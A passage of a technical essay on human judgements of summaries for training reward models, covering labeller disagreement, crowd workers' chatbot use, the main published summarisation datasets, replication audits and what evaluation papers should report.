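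Evenly split pairs are not good training data either, even though they reveal the most about the size of the gap between two summaries. A reward model has to learn how much people care about a feature, such as accuracy. If that feature creates a gap g, and a share p of people pick the better summary, the information in one label about the strength of the preference, relative to its size, is proportional to

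g²p(1 − p).

This is zero for a tie and highest when about 92% of people agree. At 60% agreement it is about a tenth of its peak, and at 99% about half. In one comparison in the data, between two summaries of a post about a road trip, 22 labellers split 11 to 11, so a single label on that pair would be equally likely to favour either summary.

The study is small, since each training set held only about 3% of the dataset's 64,832 judgements. Its test set was also a random sample, which favours training sets with a similar mix of easy and hard pairs. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random training set closely resembled the spread, but the two produced correlations of 0.69 and 0.35 for accuracy. Differences of that size can apparently arise from the choice of examples alone. The results are good evidence against training on the most disputed pairs, but much weaker evidence that a carefully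 chosen spread is better than a random sample.

More recent work has focused on what a disagreement means. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the treatment of an unreliable label should depend on why it is unreliable. They would exclude or give less weight to answers where the person had no preference, reword questions where people made up a preference on the spot, and fix the task where people misunderstood it. They would keep disagreements where people hold real but different views.

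The PluriHarms data also suggest that screening people in advance would not solve the problem of inconsistent scoring. The typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart on 37% of the similar pairs they rated. Some of those pairs differed in meaning, so not every gap was a mistake, but the inconsistency was not confined to a few careless people. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it.

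### Labels made with a chatbot

Random mistakes do limited damage, but a labeller who asks a chatbot for the answer adds its biases to the labels. If several labellers use the same chatbot, they also make the same mistakes. Suppose 30% of labels come from one chatbot that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, which is 72% of the time. Both labels in a pair will then come from the chatbot 9% of the time and match. This raises overall agreement to about 75%, so the labels will look better on a check based on agreement.

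In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones collected before ChatGPT existed, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries came from a chatbot. Five of the new summaries had been typed without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

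In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task a month later with 168 people on the research recruitment site Prolific, and estimated chatbot use at about a third. The suspected chatbot summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40% against 31%), so they are hard to catch by looking for bad work.

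These figures concern writing summaries, which is slow for people and easy for a chatbot. Picking the better of two summaries takes less effort, so people gain less by cheating. The best evidence on ordinary research tasks is much more reassuring. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their records on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time.

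That figure could be too low for summary comparisons because it leaves out other chatbots, which about three quarters of these people also used at least monthly, and because assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks. Offering fixed options doesn't prevent assistance either, since 53% of the assisted submissions involved help with a choice, a rating or another fixed type of answer.

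Suspected chatbot use can differ greatly between recruitment sites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each of two sites in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using chatbots, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%.

Fully automated respondents seem to be rare so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate by Gordon and colleagues that AI agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study by Gordon and others. Gordon and one co-author work for Prolific, but an outside researcher in the article called the analysis rigorous. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents and only 17% of AI agents passed a video attention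 check. Such a check can stop an unattended agent, but not a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot which summary is better.

### Which checks still work

Chatbots can answer ordinary attention checks, and rejecting people who finish too quickly is no better at catching chatbot users. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for other respondents, though the difference was not statistically significant.

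A record of copying and pasting was more useful. The researchers flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every written question. These rules and people's own admissions together caught every response that the researchers suspected after reading all the data. The researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and the rules would miss someone who photographs the screen and types out a short answer.

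Comparing summaries involves no typing, so a team that wants this evidence has to ask labelers to write something, such as the naive interpretations in the 2020 project or a one-sentence reason for their choice. Software can also record when someone copies the whole source text, although they may have an innocent reason.

Questions with obvious answers still catch some people who use chatbots. Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though every chatbot they tested got it right. They suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. Easy benchmark items would expose the careless clicking, but not someone who gave the chatbot every comparison.

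For that case, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that needs neither written text nor trusted answers. Researchers first have a model label the items, then measure how far each person's answers match other people's beyond what the model's labels would explain. Suppose the model prefers summary A on 100 pairs. Careful labellers will choose B on some of them, and often on the same ones. Someone who copies the model will never choose B, and someone who adds a few random Bs to hide the copying will usually put them on pairs where careful labellers chose A.

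The method worked on real crowdsourced datasets. It requires overlapping labels, which a shared pool supplies. But an honest labeller who judges much as the model does would also score low, so a low score is better treated as a reason to talk to the labeller than as proof of cheating.

Asking people not to use a chatbot can reduce its use but doesn't eliminate it. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky's team asked some of them directly not to use one and showed the abstract as an image to make it harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 28% to 16%. However, people who received the direct request kept fewer keywords in the summaries they wrote themselves. Blocking copy and paste can also cause problems. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29% of people gave one-word or irrelevant answers, and the researchers lost their best evidence of chatbot use.

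Self-reports are unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people whom Veselovsky's team had caught by strict rules admitted using AI. Past approvals don't help either, because researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data. These included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and were made under instructions that clearly banned AI.

Checking each person's record over many tasks is more promising, because a few people do most of the cheating. In the same data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and removing those workers would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%. In projects that rely on a few people, as Anthropic's did, one heavy chatbot user could affect the dataset far more than a 1% average suggests.

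The 2020 results support keeping doubtful labels when the errors are honest mistakes, but keeping labels suspected of coming from an AI model is riskier because their errors are shared. A team can mark these labels and train the reward model with and without them. It should leave them out of any test set for AI judges, since a judge built on a similar model would get credit for making the same errors.

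## How published datasets of summary judgements compare

Collecting judgements is expensive, so many teams reuse published ones. The table covers the main datasets from earlier sections and adds SEAHORSE, which Clark, Rijhwani and colleagues (2023) built to test automatic scores in several languages. The last two rows cover judgements of summaries written by large language models, from *References Matter* (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2026).

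A decimal that follows a percentage is corrected for chance. The symbol α stands for Krippendorff's alpha. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Dataset | Source texts | Systems judged | Labellers and training | Form of judgement | Labels per item | Agreement between labellers | Size and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019 | Reddit posts, news | GPT-2 models | Scale AI's freelancers; short instructions, about 100 examples | Best of four | 1 (5 for about 5% of items) | 46% (0.28) | 60,000 labels for the main models; some released |
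| OpenAI 2020, comparisons | Reddit posts, a little news | Models of 2020 | About 80 contractors; paid training, regular feedback | Better of two, with confidence | Usually 1 | 72% (0.44) | 64,832 for training, plus test data; released |
| OpenAI 2020, ratings | Reddit posts, news | Models of 2020 | OpenAI's contractors; separate instructions | 1 to 7 for four qualities | – | – | 14,897 sets of ratings; released |
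| *SummEval* | News | 16 systems of 2017–2019 | Crowd workers; three experts, who revised their scores | 1 to 5 for four qualities | 8 | α = 0.49 (crowd), 0.71 (experts) | 1,600 summaries; released |
| RoSE | Mostly news | 28 systems | Crowd workers | Yes/no for each fact | – | α = 0.76 | About 22,000 judged summaries; released |
| SEAHORSE | Texts in six languages | Nine, counting the references | – | Questions on six qualities | – | – | 96,000 summaries; released |
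| DeFacto | News | One model, PEGASUS | Crowd workers who passed a test | Error check and correction | 1 (3 for a sample) | 0.53 on whether there is an error | 2,561 summaries; released |
| *References Matter* | 48 documents in several genres | Four language models, five human summaries | Three master's students | 1 to 5 for four qualities | – | – | 432 summaries |
| Liu and colleagues | Novels, science, news, talks, EU law | Five models of 2026, one human summary | 167 crowd workers who passed a test | 1 to 5 for four qualities, and a ranking of six | 3 | α = 0.70 to 0.84 | 1,820 sources, six summaries each |

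The datasets report their sizes in different units, including labels, rankings and comparisons. In the 2019 dataset, about 5% of items went to five labellers, so the 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 sets of four summaries. Liu's labellers produced 5,460 rankings, each containing 15 comparisons, for a total of 81,900. That is more than OpenAI's 64,832, but it covers only 1,820 sources. *Who can we trust?* (2026) turns *SummEval*'s ratings into comparisons, which gives up to 120 pairs per article for each quality, or up to 12,000 across the same 100 articles. Comparisons that share an article are not independent, so these totals make the data's coverage look larger than it is.

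### Why the agreement figures cannot be ranked

Only the two OpenAI percentages convert directly, because each labeller chose from a fixed number of options. But the two were measured on different summaries, and OpenAI's 2020 figures for labellers and researchers exclude ties.

DeFacto's chance-corrected agreement of 0.53 means that its workers gave the same answer roughly 81% of the time. They found errors in 71% of summaries, and two people who say "error" that often at random will match 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). Adding 0.53 of the remaining 41% gives 81% (0.59 + 0.53 × 0.41). If the correction had assumed a coin toss, as it does for the 2020 comparisons, the same answers would have scored about 0.61.

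For RoSE, chance-corrected agreement on individual facts was 0.75. If a typical summary contains about 40% of the facts, as it did for the two systems described earlier, that corresponds to about 88% identical answers. OpenAI's labellers matched 72% of the time, but RoSE's were not necessarily better, because it is easier to say whether a summary mentions a fact than which of two summaries is better.

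Correcting for chance can also give near-perfect agreement a very low score. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that remember users' preferences, one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. On another question they agreed every time, and kappa was undefined. Neither result shows whether they could recognise a bad item, since there were almost none.

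For ratings, α depends on how much the summaries differ in quality. It is roughly

V/(V + E),

where V is the variance in the summaries' true quality and E is the variance of the labellers' errors. Suppose E is 0.25. If V is 0.75, agreement is 0.75. If every system improves and V falls to 0.25, agreement drops to 0.50, although the labellers are just as careful as before. A dataset that includes some terrible systems therefore has an advantage.

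The two highest α values for ratings also reflect how the researchers handled disagreement. The α for *SummEval*'s experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they saw each other's scores and rechecked those on which they differed most. Liu's team admitted only 167 of 787 applicants, sent reminders whenever α fell below 0.70, and excluded people whose scores stopped agreeing with everyone else's. These are sensible ways to get consistent ratings, but they make an α of about 0.70 partly a requirement that the published ratings had to meet.

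Correlation measures something different from agreement. If one labeller always scores two points higher than another, their scores have a correlation of 1 but never match. To pass Liu's entry test, applicants needed scores that correlated at 0.65 or above with an expert's on every quality, which does not mean they had to match 65% of the expert's scores.

### What the 2020 release contains

OpenAI's 2020 release is the best documented of these datasets. Each row of the comparison files contains a post, two summaries, the name of the policy that wrote each summary and the labeller's choice. Each row also has an anonymous labeller code and a batch number, which other researchers can use to measure how often two labellers agreed, leave out one person's labels or look for drift between batches.

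Many rows include the labeller's confidence on the 9-point scale and their naive interpretations of the summaries. According to the project's README, labellers could edit these interpretations after reading the post, so they are not always first impressions. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) report in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that some training rows have no confidence value, but all the validation rows do.

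The README includes one full comparison. A Reddit user has had a car accident and wants to know how to get an investigation into the other driver's speed. A trained model's summary misreports a slide of two or three metres as "2-3m damage". The user's own summary includes the request for an investigation but barely describes the crash, and the labeller noted of it, "Unclear what happened." The labeller still chose the user's summary, with a confidence value of 8. Without the note, a researcher would see a clear preference for that summary but not its main fault.

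The ratings also come with notes. In the README's example, the reference summary of a football article says Newcastle are 13th in the table, a detail that is not in the article. The labeller wrote "13th??" and gave the summary 5 for accuracy, the most the instructions allowed, and 3 overall.

The release also splits its validation data in two. OpenAI used posts marked "valid1" to choose between models during the project and kept those marked "valid2" for its final results. A team comparing its own model with OpenAI's published figures should use only "valid2".

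The training comparisons cover 47 combinations of policies, and the Reddit validation comparisons cover 241. The validation comparisons also include larger models, models with no summarisation training, policies that had drifted far from their starting point, and post titles. Huang and colleagues consider them a good test of whether a reward model can handle unfamiliar summaries, and their own reward models were less accurate on them than on the training data.

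The posts in OpenAI's filtered training collection cover a narrow range of subjects. The forum r/relationships supplied 63,324 of them, or 54%, and the share rises to about two thirds when the other relationship forums are included. r/Cooking supplied 114. Stiennon's team cited their models' good results on news as evidence that the narrow range had not made the models too specialised. But a team working on medical or legal summaries would learn little from these labels about which details matter to its readers.

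Republished copies of a dataset can describe it wrongly. Baselight's *OpenAI Summarization Corpus* says workers wrote the summaries, although models wrote most of them. It also lists the whole set as public domain, but OpenAI's README gives a licence for the Reddit collection that requires attribution. Anyone publishing work based on the data should start from the original documentation.

### Why the row counts do not match

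Stiennon and colleagues give the size of their dataset as 64,832 comparisons, but the files are much larger:

| File | Rows |
|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 92,858 |
| Validation comparisons | 86,086, including 2,284 on news |
| Ratings (two files) | 8,585 and 6,312 |

Most of the difference arises because the 64,832 comparisons are only those used for training, and OpenAI describes the evaluation data as an addition to them. An appendix table lists how many labels the final reward model was trained on for each combination of policies, and these add up to 64,709, almost the same number.

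That still leaves about 28,000 extra rows in the training file. One combination, two summaries by the larger imitation model, accounts for 5,614 of them and does not appear in the appendix table. The other 46 combinations appear in both the table and the file, but the file has up to 51% more rows for each.

Repeated labels probably explain many of these. Each row is one person's judgement, so a comparison that several people judged takes up several rows. Gooding and Mansoor found one comparison with 22 labels. But repeats are unlikely to explain all of them, because only 10% to 20% of each labeller's work came from the shared pool, and bringing the 46 combinations down to the appendix figures means removing 26% of their rows.

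Later batches may supply the rest. According to the README, the training data is in batches 3 to 10 and later batches are "primarily evaluation", which suggests that they also contain some training rows. The README calls this the training data for "sup4", but that is an imitation model that did not learn from comparisons, so it presumably means the final reward model, "rm4". A user could check by keeping only batches 3 to 10, removing repeats and counting the remaining rows.

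Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on all 92,858 rows, 43% more than the published figure, so their results are not a like-for-like test of OpenAI's. Splitting the rows at random also risks putting one person's verdict on a pair in the training set and another's in the test set, which splitting by post avoids.

### SummEval, SEAHORSE and the age of the systems

*SummEval* collected ratings of summaries from newer systems because the existing data was ageing. Researchers had been testing automatic scores on summaries from official evaluations held in the 2000s. Peyrard had shown in 2019 that the scores agreed with each other on summaries of that quality but diverged on better ones. For *SummEval*, five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary for coherence, consistency (whether the article supports it), fluency and relevance. They saw summaries in groups of five, always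 including the reference, so that every group had a common point of comparison.

Those systems are now old too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes this problem in search engine evaluation. A test on old systems can show that an AI judge can identify what was good at the time, but not that it will identify the next advance. The paper recommends adding recent systems regularly and repeating the test.

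In *SummEval*, the experts gave 12 of the 17 systems in the results table an average consistency score of at least 4.8 out of 5, so these scores do little to separate the better systems. The accurate systems also tended to copy. A simple measure of the length of copied passages had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the experts' consistency scores, and only two of the automatic scores correlated more strongly. A metric could therefore do well on *SummEval* by rewarding copying, and then fail on a model that writes in new words.

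SEAHORSE is broader, with 96,000 summaries in six languages from four existing collections. People judged whether each summary was comprehensible, free of repetition, grammatical, supported by the source, concise and focused on the main ideas. A team can use it to check whether a metric that works in English also works in, say, Turkish or Vietnamese. But the summaries date from 2023 or earlier, so it has the same problem with new systems.

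Researchers still rely on *SummEval*. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) used 700 of its summaries to test AI judges, including models from the Qwen3.5 family. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) found that papers use it inconsistently. Some have AI judges score one summary at a time or compare two, although the human judges saw five together. Others change the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–100, or leave out the original definition of fluency. Two papers that report agreement with *SummEval* may therefore have given their AI judges different tasks.

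*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on several kinds of text. The judges' average rank correlation with *SummEval*'s experts was 0.17 for consistency and 0.14 for fluency, compared with 0.35 for the correctness of chatbot replies. Without ties, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that a judge ordered 57% of pairs as the experts did.

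When nearly every summary scores close to 5, small differences of opinion change the ranking, so the low correlations are not enough to conclude that these models can't judge summaries. But the ceiling is probably not the only problem, because the judges' scores typically differed from the experts' by about 1.7 points. Clearer instructions raised the correlations only to about 0.19. A newer set of summaries with a wider range of errors would help to show how much of the problem comes from the judges and how much from the data.

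### Do judgements of old systems still help?

In a direct test, people would judge old and new systems side by side, and researchers would check whether a metric chosen on the old systems ranks the new ones correctly. The closest evidence is from *References Matter*, which repeated *SummEval*'s rating task on newer models. The lower correlations for ROUGE mentioned earlier suggest that a good result on old summaries does not carry over to new ones.

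Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of the five models changed from one collection to another, so even a recent dataset may not identify the best system for a different kind of text.

Liu's team notes that CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the sources of several of these datasets, are probably in the training data of many language models. To see whether this had affected their own results, they had people write new summaries that no model could have seen. With these summaries, the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew in every collection. The new writers may have been better than the original ones, but the result is a good reason to include some unpublished texts in any test.

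Old judgements seem to hold up better as training data. Huang's team used the 2020 comparisons to train Pythia, a family of open models from 2023. Their versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, though GPT-3.5, not people, compared the summaries. The qualities that make a short summary of a Reddit post useful have probably not changed much since 2020.

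The reward model still made mistakes that a careful reader would catch. In one post, a mother wakes the writer with a loud television, and the writer retaliates by playing "Gangnam Style" until the walls vibrate. A summary by the smallest trained model wrongly attributes the wall-shaking noise to the mother. The reward model scored this summary 1.33 and the accurate reference 1.34, so it predicted that people were almost equally likely to prefer either one. This is one example out of many, but training on labels for weaker models' summaries may not be enough for a reward model to penalise this kind of error.

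### Labels from AI judges

Some datasets use AI judges instead of people. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) built FeedSum, a training set of language models' feedback on how faithful, complete and concise summaries are. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries by four models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge.

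At the 110 seconds per pair assumed earlier, one person would need about 37 hours to judge the 1,200 pairs once. That would cost $440 at $12 an hour, the average wage set for *SummEval*'s crowd workers. AI judges make it practical to judge the pairs again with the two summaries in the opposite order, which exposes any bias towards the first summary.

These labels are useful for studying the judges. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that the judges decided, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When OpenAI's labellers compared two summaries by the same model in 2020, they chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time. This comparison is rough because the summaries were different, and the longer ones may have been better. Only human labels on the same pairs could settle that. Training on AI labels without checking them risks teaching a model to write long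 summaries.

### Choosing a dataset

The 2020 comparisons are the obvious choice for training a reward model on short summaries, because they are plentiful, they cover many policies, and OpenAI has shown that they work. The 2019 labels are mainly useful for studying how labelling goes wrong.

A general assistant that sometimes summarises needs broader data. *HelpSteer* (2023) included summarisation among its prompts. About 200 people in the United States rated the responses using detailed guidelines, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains human preferences across many tasks and languages. Both datasets also cover tasks other than summarisation, so a team should check how many judgements of summaries each one contains.

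The best dataset for testing a metric depends on what the metric measures. RoSE is best for coverage, because its scores come from individual facts. DeFacto pairs inaccurate summaries with their corrections, so it is a good test of whether a metric detects small errors, though all the summaries come from one model. For product reviews, *One Prompt To Rule Them All* has 8,736 ratings of 416 summaries. *SummEval* is still useful for comparison with earlier papers, but a metric for current systems also needs a test on current summaries, which can be small. *References Matter* used only three students and 432 summaries.

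Studying disagreement requires several labels for each item, which most of the 2020 comparisons lack. *SummEval* has eight sets of ratings per summary. Outside summarisation, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines two datasets of chatbot replies, MultiPref, with four labels for each pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Their agreement figures, 0.27 and 0.39, are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, so they are not comparable with the 0.44 for OpenAI's comparisons. HelpSteer2 also added labellers when the first ratings differed widely, so its items with the most labels are not typical.

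When readers want different things, a majority label may be the wrong target. In the final round of *Information Satisfaction* (2026), people preferred a summary personalised for them to a generic one in 79 of 125 comparisons. Using Llama instead of DeepSeek for the personalised summary more than halved its odds of being preferred. To study preferences like these, a team needs to know who made each judgement and what that person wanted to learn from the text.

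## What to report so that others can judge the data

Few papers describe in detail the people who made the judgements, and many leave out more basic facts. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) listed 20 things that a paper should report about a human evaluation and looked for them in 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

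### The 2026 audit

The auditors began with 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 in which people evaluated free-form text, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. Five people then read a sample and found 284 papers that fitted, including 26 about summarisation. GPT-4o-mini labelled the rest, and the team used its answers only for questions where it matched the human readers more than 75% of the time.

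Nearly all of the 284 papers named the qualities that people judged, and most gave the number of items (85%) and of labellers (77%). About half included the instructions. Only 29% mentioned payment, 22% described steps to ensure quality, and 6% mentioned filtering the data. Just under 10% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. None used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

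Papers that gave these numbers typically used three labellers, and the median number of items was 170. If each item is one comparison, the formula given earlier implies that 170 items are enough to detect a true win rate of about 61%, but not one much closer to 50%.

The audit's figures probably understate the gaps in reporting, because a paper got credit for any information at all. Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar (2026), in *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues*, say they paid the people who summarised their witness interviews according to "the institute's norms". That would count as reporting payment, but it doesn't show whether the pay was fair. They also report a kappa of 0.83, but it measures agreement between two people labelling parts of each interview, not the quality of the summaries.

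The auditors' own labels contain some noise. Three helpers trained for three weeks, until everyone reached 73% agreement, and then worked through separate batches of papers. One of the two lead researchers spot-checked 105 papers that others had read. The final agreement test used only five papers. According to the methods section, the helpers matched the lead researchers on yes/no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. However, a paragraph that Mei and colleagues offer as a model of good reporting gives these figures as 73% and 0.54.

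An appendix table also lists standard errors of around 0.1 percentage points, which are far too small for 284 papers. A caption elsewhere in the paper indicates that the correct figure is up to three points. The team seems to have divided this figure by the square root of 500, the number of times it resampled the data. Neither mistake affects the main finding, since an error of three points cannot turn 29% into a majority.

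By the audit's counts, the share of papers on free-form text that included human evaluation fell from 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, although the number that did rose from 573 to 872.

More of these evaluations now serve to check AI judges. At EMNLP, the share of papers in which people and AI judges assessed the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. The drop in 2025 makes the trend uncertain, although Mei and colleagues call it a rise. The figures also come from GPT-4o-mini, which answered this question correctly only 76% of the time. The team saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that checked AI judges, even though errors in the human labels can affect every later study that relies on the judge.

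### Attempts to repeat evaluations

Missing details matter most when others try to repeat an evaluation. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, selected 116 papers from 2018 to 2022 whose evaluations they could afford to repeat. Fewer than 5% of these papers gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation, and 59 of the 116 left unclear how many people took part.

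The team wrote to ask about all 116 papers and received replies for 39% of them. Many of those who replied could not help, most often because they had left a university post and nobody had kept the files. Some commercial groups withheld details for business reasons. After several rounds of questions, the team had full details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%.

It chose six of these experiments to repeat. While preparing to repeat them, it found flaws, errors or software bugs in all but one, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. Readers of the published papers could not have found these problems, because the team discovered them only by examining how each experiment had worked in practice.

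The researchers then changed their plan, correcting and standardising experiments before having other laboratories run them. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats, six of which are shown in the table.

| What people judged | Pairs of systems in the same order as before | What happened to the scores |
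|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries in another language were | 6 of 6 | Almost identical |
| How readable questions about children's stories were | 3 of 3 | All fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points out of 5 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 of 15 | The best system became the worst |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 1 of 3 | The best system's error rate rose from 16% to 57% |
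| Which extractive summary was better, first repeat | 1 of 1 | The gap shrank |
| Which extractive summary was better, second repeat | 0 of 1 | The order reversed |

Small sample size may fully explain why the two repeats of the extractive-summary test appear to contradict each other. In the original study, the MemSum system had an average rank of 1.38 and NeuSum 1.57, where 1 is best. MemSum led by 0.06 in one repeat, and NeuSum led by 0.03 in the other. The original gap of 0.19 corresponds to a win rate of about 60%, which needs roughly 200 comparisons to confirm, but the test had only about 32 items per system. A power analysis would have shown the original researchers that their result might not be replicated.

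Individual labels let readers see how much a result depends on the rule for combining them, which one set of averages cannot show. In the test of scientific definitions, two people checked each definition, and the 57% counts only those that both thought contained an error. If one person finding an error is enough, all three systems in the repeat have the same error rate, 78%. In the original study, both rules ranked the systems in the same order.

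The organisers did not have all the individual labels for some of the original experiments, so they could not measure how often the old and new judges agreed on each item. One paper published its scores only as a bar chart, and the team repeating the experiment had to estimate them by counting pixels. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, failed to reproduce a test of how fluent some machine-written text was. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one of the responses than the original participants were. Without the original participants' answers, it is hard to tell whether this was due to a few unusual people or a general difference in how people understood the task.

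A failed repeat does not prove that the original was wrong, because the new judges may be the unusual ones. When two repeats disagree, the 2025 organisers ask AI judges to evaluate the same systems and treat the result the AI judges support as more likely to be right. This is risky if the AI judges share a bias with one group of people. The repeats are also weak evidence about evaluations in general, because the organisers could include only experiments whose authors had kept detailed records.

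### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, provide a form for recording these details, called the Human Evaluation Datasheet. It has five sections:

1. The paper, the materials and whom to contact.
2. The systems, including their inputs, outputs and languages.
3. The sample of outputs, the people who judge them and the design of the experiment.
4. Each quality that people judge, with its name, definition and scale.
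5. Ethics.

Questions in earlier versions often covered several facts at once, which made it easy to leave one out. Version 2.0 had a single question about what kind of people judged the outputs. Version 3.0 has separate questions about whether they were experts in the subject, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them and whether any researchers took part. It also has separate questions about agreement between people and about how consistently one person judges the same item twice. Three questions cover statistical power, and others cover recruitment, training, quality checks and whether people could ask for help.

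The form has fields for the name labellers saw for each quality and the matching name in a standard list. This helps readers work out whether one study's "clarity" is the same as another's "coherence".

Ideally, a team completes the form before collecting judgements and publishes it as a commitment to the design. Readers can then check that the team did not choose its rule for excluding people after seeing the results. The software can turn the completed form into an appendix or a file that other programs can read and compare.

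The datasheet suits a single evaluation better than a preference dataset built over many months. During their project, Stiennon and colleagues tightened their procedures, hired new people and changed the policies they sampled from, so no single description fits all their labels. The form records whether people received money, some other reward or nothing, but not how much they received. Its participant count also leaves out anyone the researchers later excluded, so a project that hired 80 people and rejected half would report 40, and readers couldn't tell how selective it was.

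### The 2020 project against the audit's criteria

OpenAI's 2020 paper is a useful test of the 20 criteria because it discloses an unusual amount about its labelling. The table applies the criteria as leniently as the audit did, but to the whole paper, whereas the auditors considered only the first evaluation each paper described.

| What to report | Share of the 284 papers | OpenAI's 2020 paper |
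|---|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% | Yes: six for comparisons, four for ratings |
| Reason for the choice of qualities or method | 52% | Yes: a summary should serve someone who cannot see the post |
| Earlier work that supports the choice | 26% | Yes, for using comparisons instead of ratings |
| Instructions | 52% | Yes: an excerpt for comparisons, definitions and scales for ratings |
| Number of labellers | 77% | Unclear: the acknowledgements name 36, but the account of the labelling gives no total |
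| Number of items | 85% | Yes |
| Power analysis | 0% | No |
| Where labellers came from | 35% | Yes: Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge |
| Entry requirements | 14% | Yes: minimum speed and agreement, without figures |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% | Yes: training, feedback and shared items |
| Interface | 28% | Yes: screenshots |
| Payment | 29% | Yes: by the hour, without the rate |
| Ethics review | 11% | No |
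| Labeller demographics | 71% | Yes: a survey of 21 people |
| Agreement | 46% | Yes, for several kinds of comparison |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% | No |
| How the team handled disagreement | 31% | Yes |
| Data filtering | 6% | Yes, including attempts that failed |
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18% | Yes |
| Standard errors or similar | 10% | Yes |

That comes to 16 out of 20, which would put it ahead of almost every paper in the audit. But in this count, a vague answer earns as much credit as a full one. The paper reports that its training set took thousands of hours of labelling but gives no pay rate, so readers can't work out what the labellers earned or what a similar project would cost. It also doesn't report how many recruits failed to meet the entry requirements.

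When the number of comparisons is missing, readers can estimate it from the agreement rate and its standard error. If the comparisons were independent, a standard error of two points on an agreement rate of 77% implies about 440 of them, and four points on 73% implies about 120. These estimates are rough because the published errors are rounded, and the exact numbers could have been given in a few words.

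Under the 20 criteria, the paper earns little or no extra credit for its most useful disclosures. It reports separate agreement rates for easy and hard pairs, but one overall rate would have scored as well. It also gains nothing for reporting that filtering failed, although this could save another team from throwing away good data. None of the criteria covers whether a team has released its individual labels, as OpenAI did.

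The demographic survey was voluntary and anonymous, and only 21 of the roughly 80 labellers took part. Of these, 62% were women, 43% described themselves as white, and about 85% had a university degree. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

The nationality percentages are consistent with 20 answers, nine of them from Americans. If 80 people worked on the project, the share of Americans could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 60 were American, to 86%, if all of them were. The survey also counts people rather than labels, so if a few labellers produced most of the labels, the dataset could mainly reflect the judgements of people who did not answer.

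Readers most need to know who the labellers are and how many labels each group supplied when the labellers are supposed to represent the public or the users of a forum.

### A reporting template

This template is for a preference dataset. It leaves out facts that nearly every paper already gives, such as the name of the model.

| What to report | The question it lets a reader answer |
|---|---|
| Whose standard the labels should follow: the researchers', the labellers' own or a community's | When a labeller and a researcher disagree, who is right? |
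| The full instructions, with the date of every change | Did labellers misjudge a summary, or did they do what the instructions asked? |
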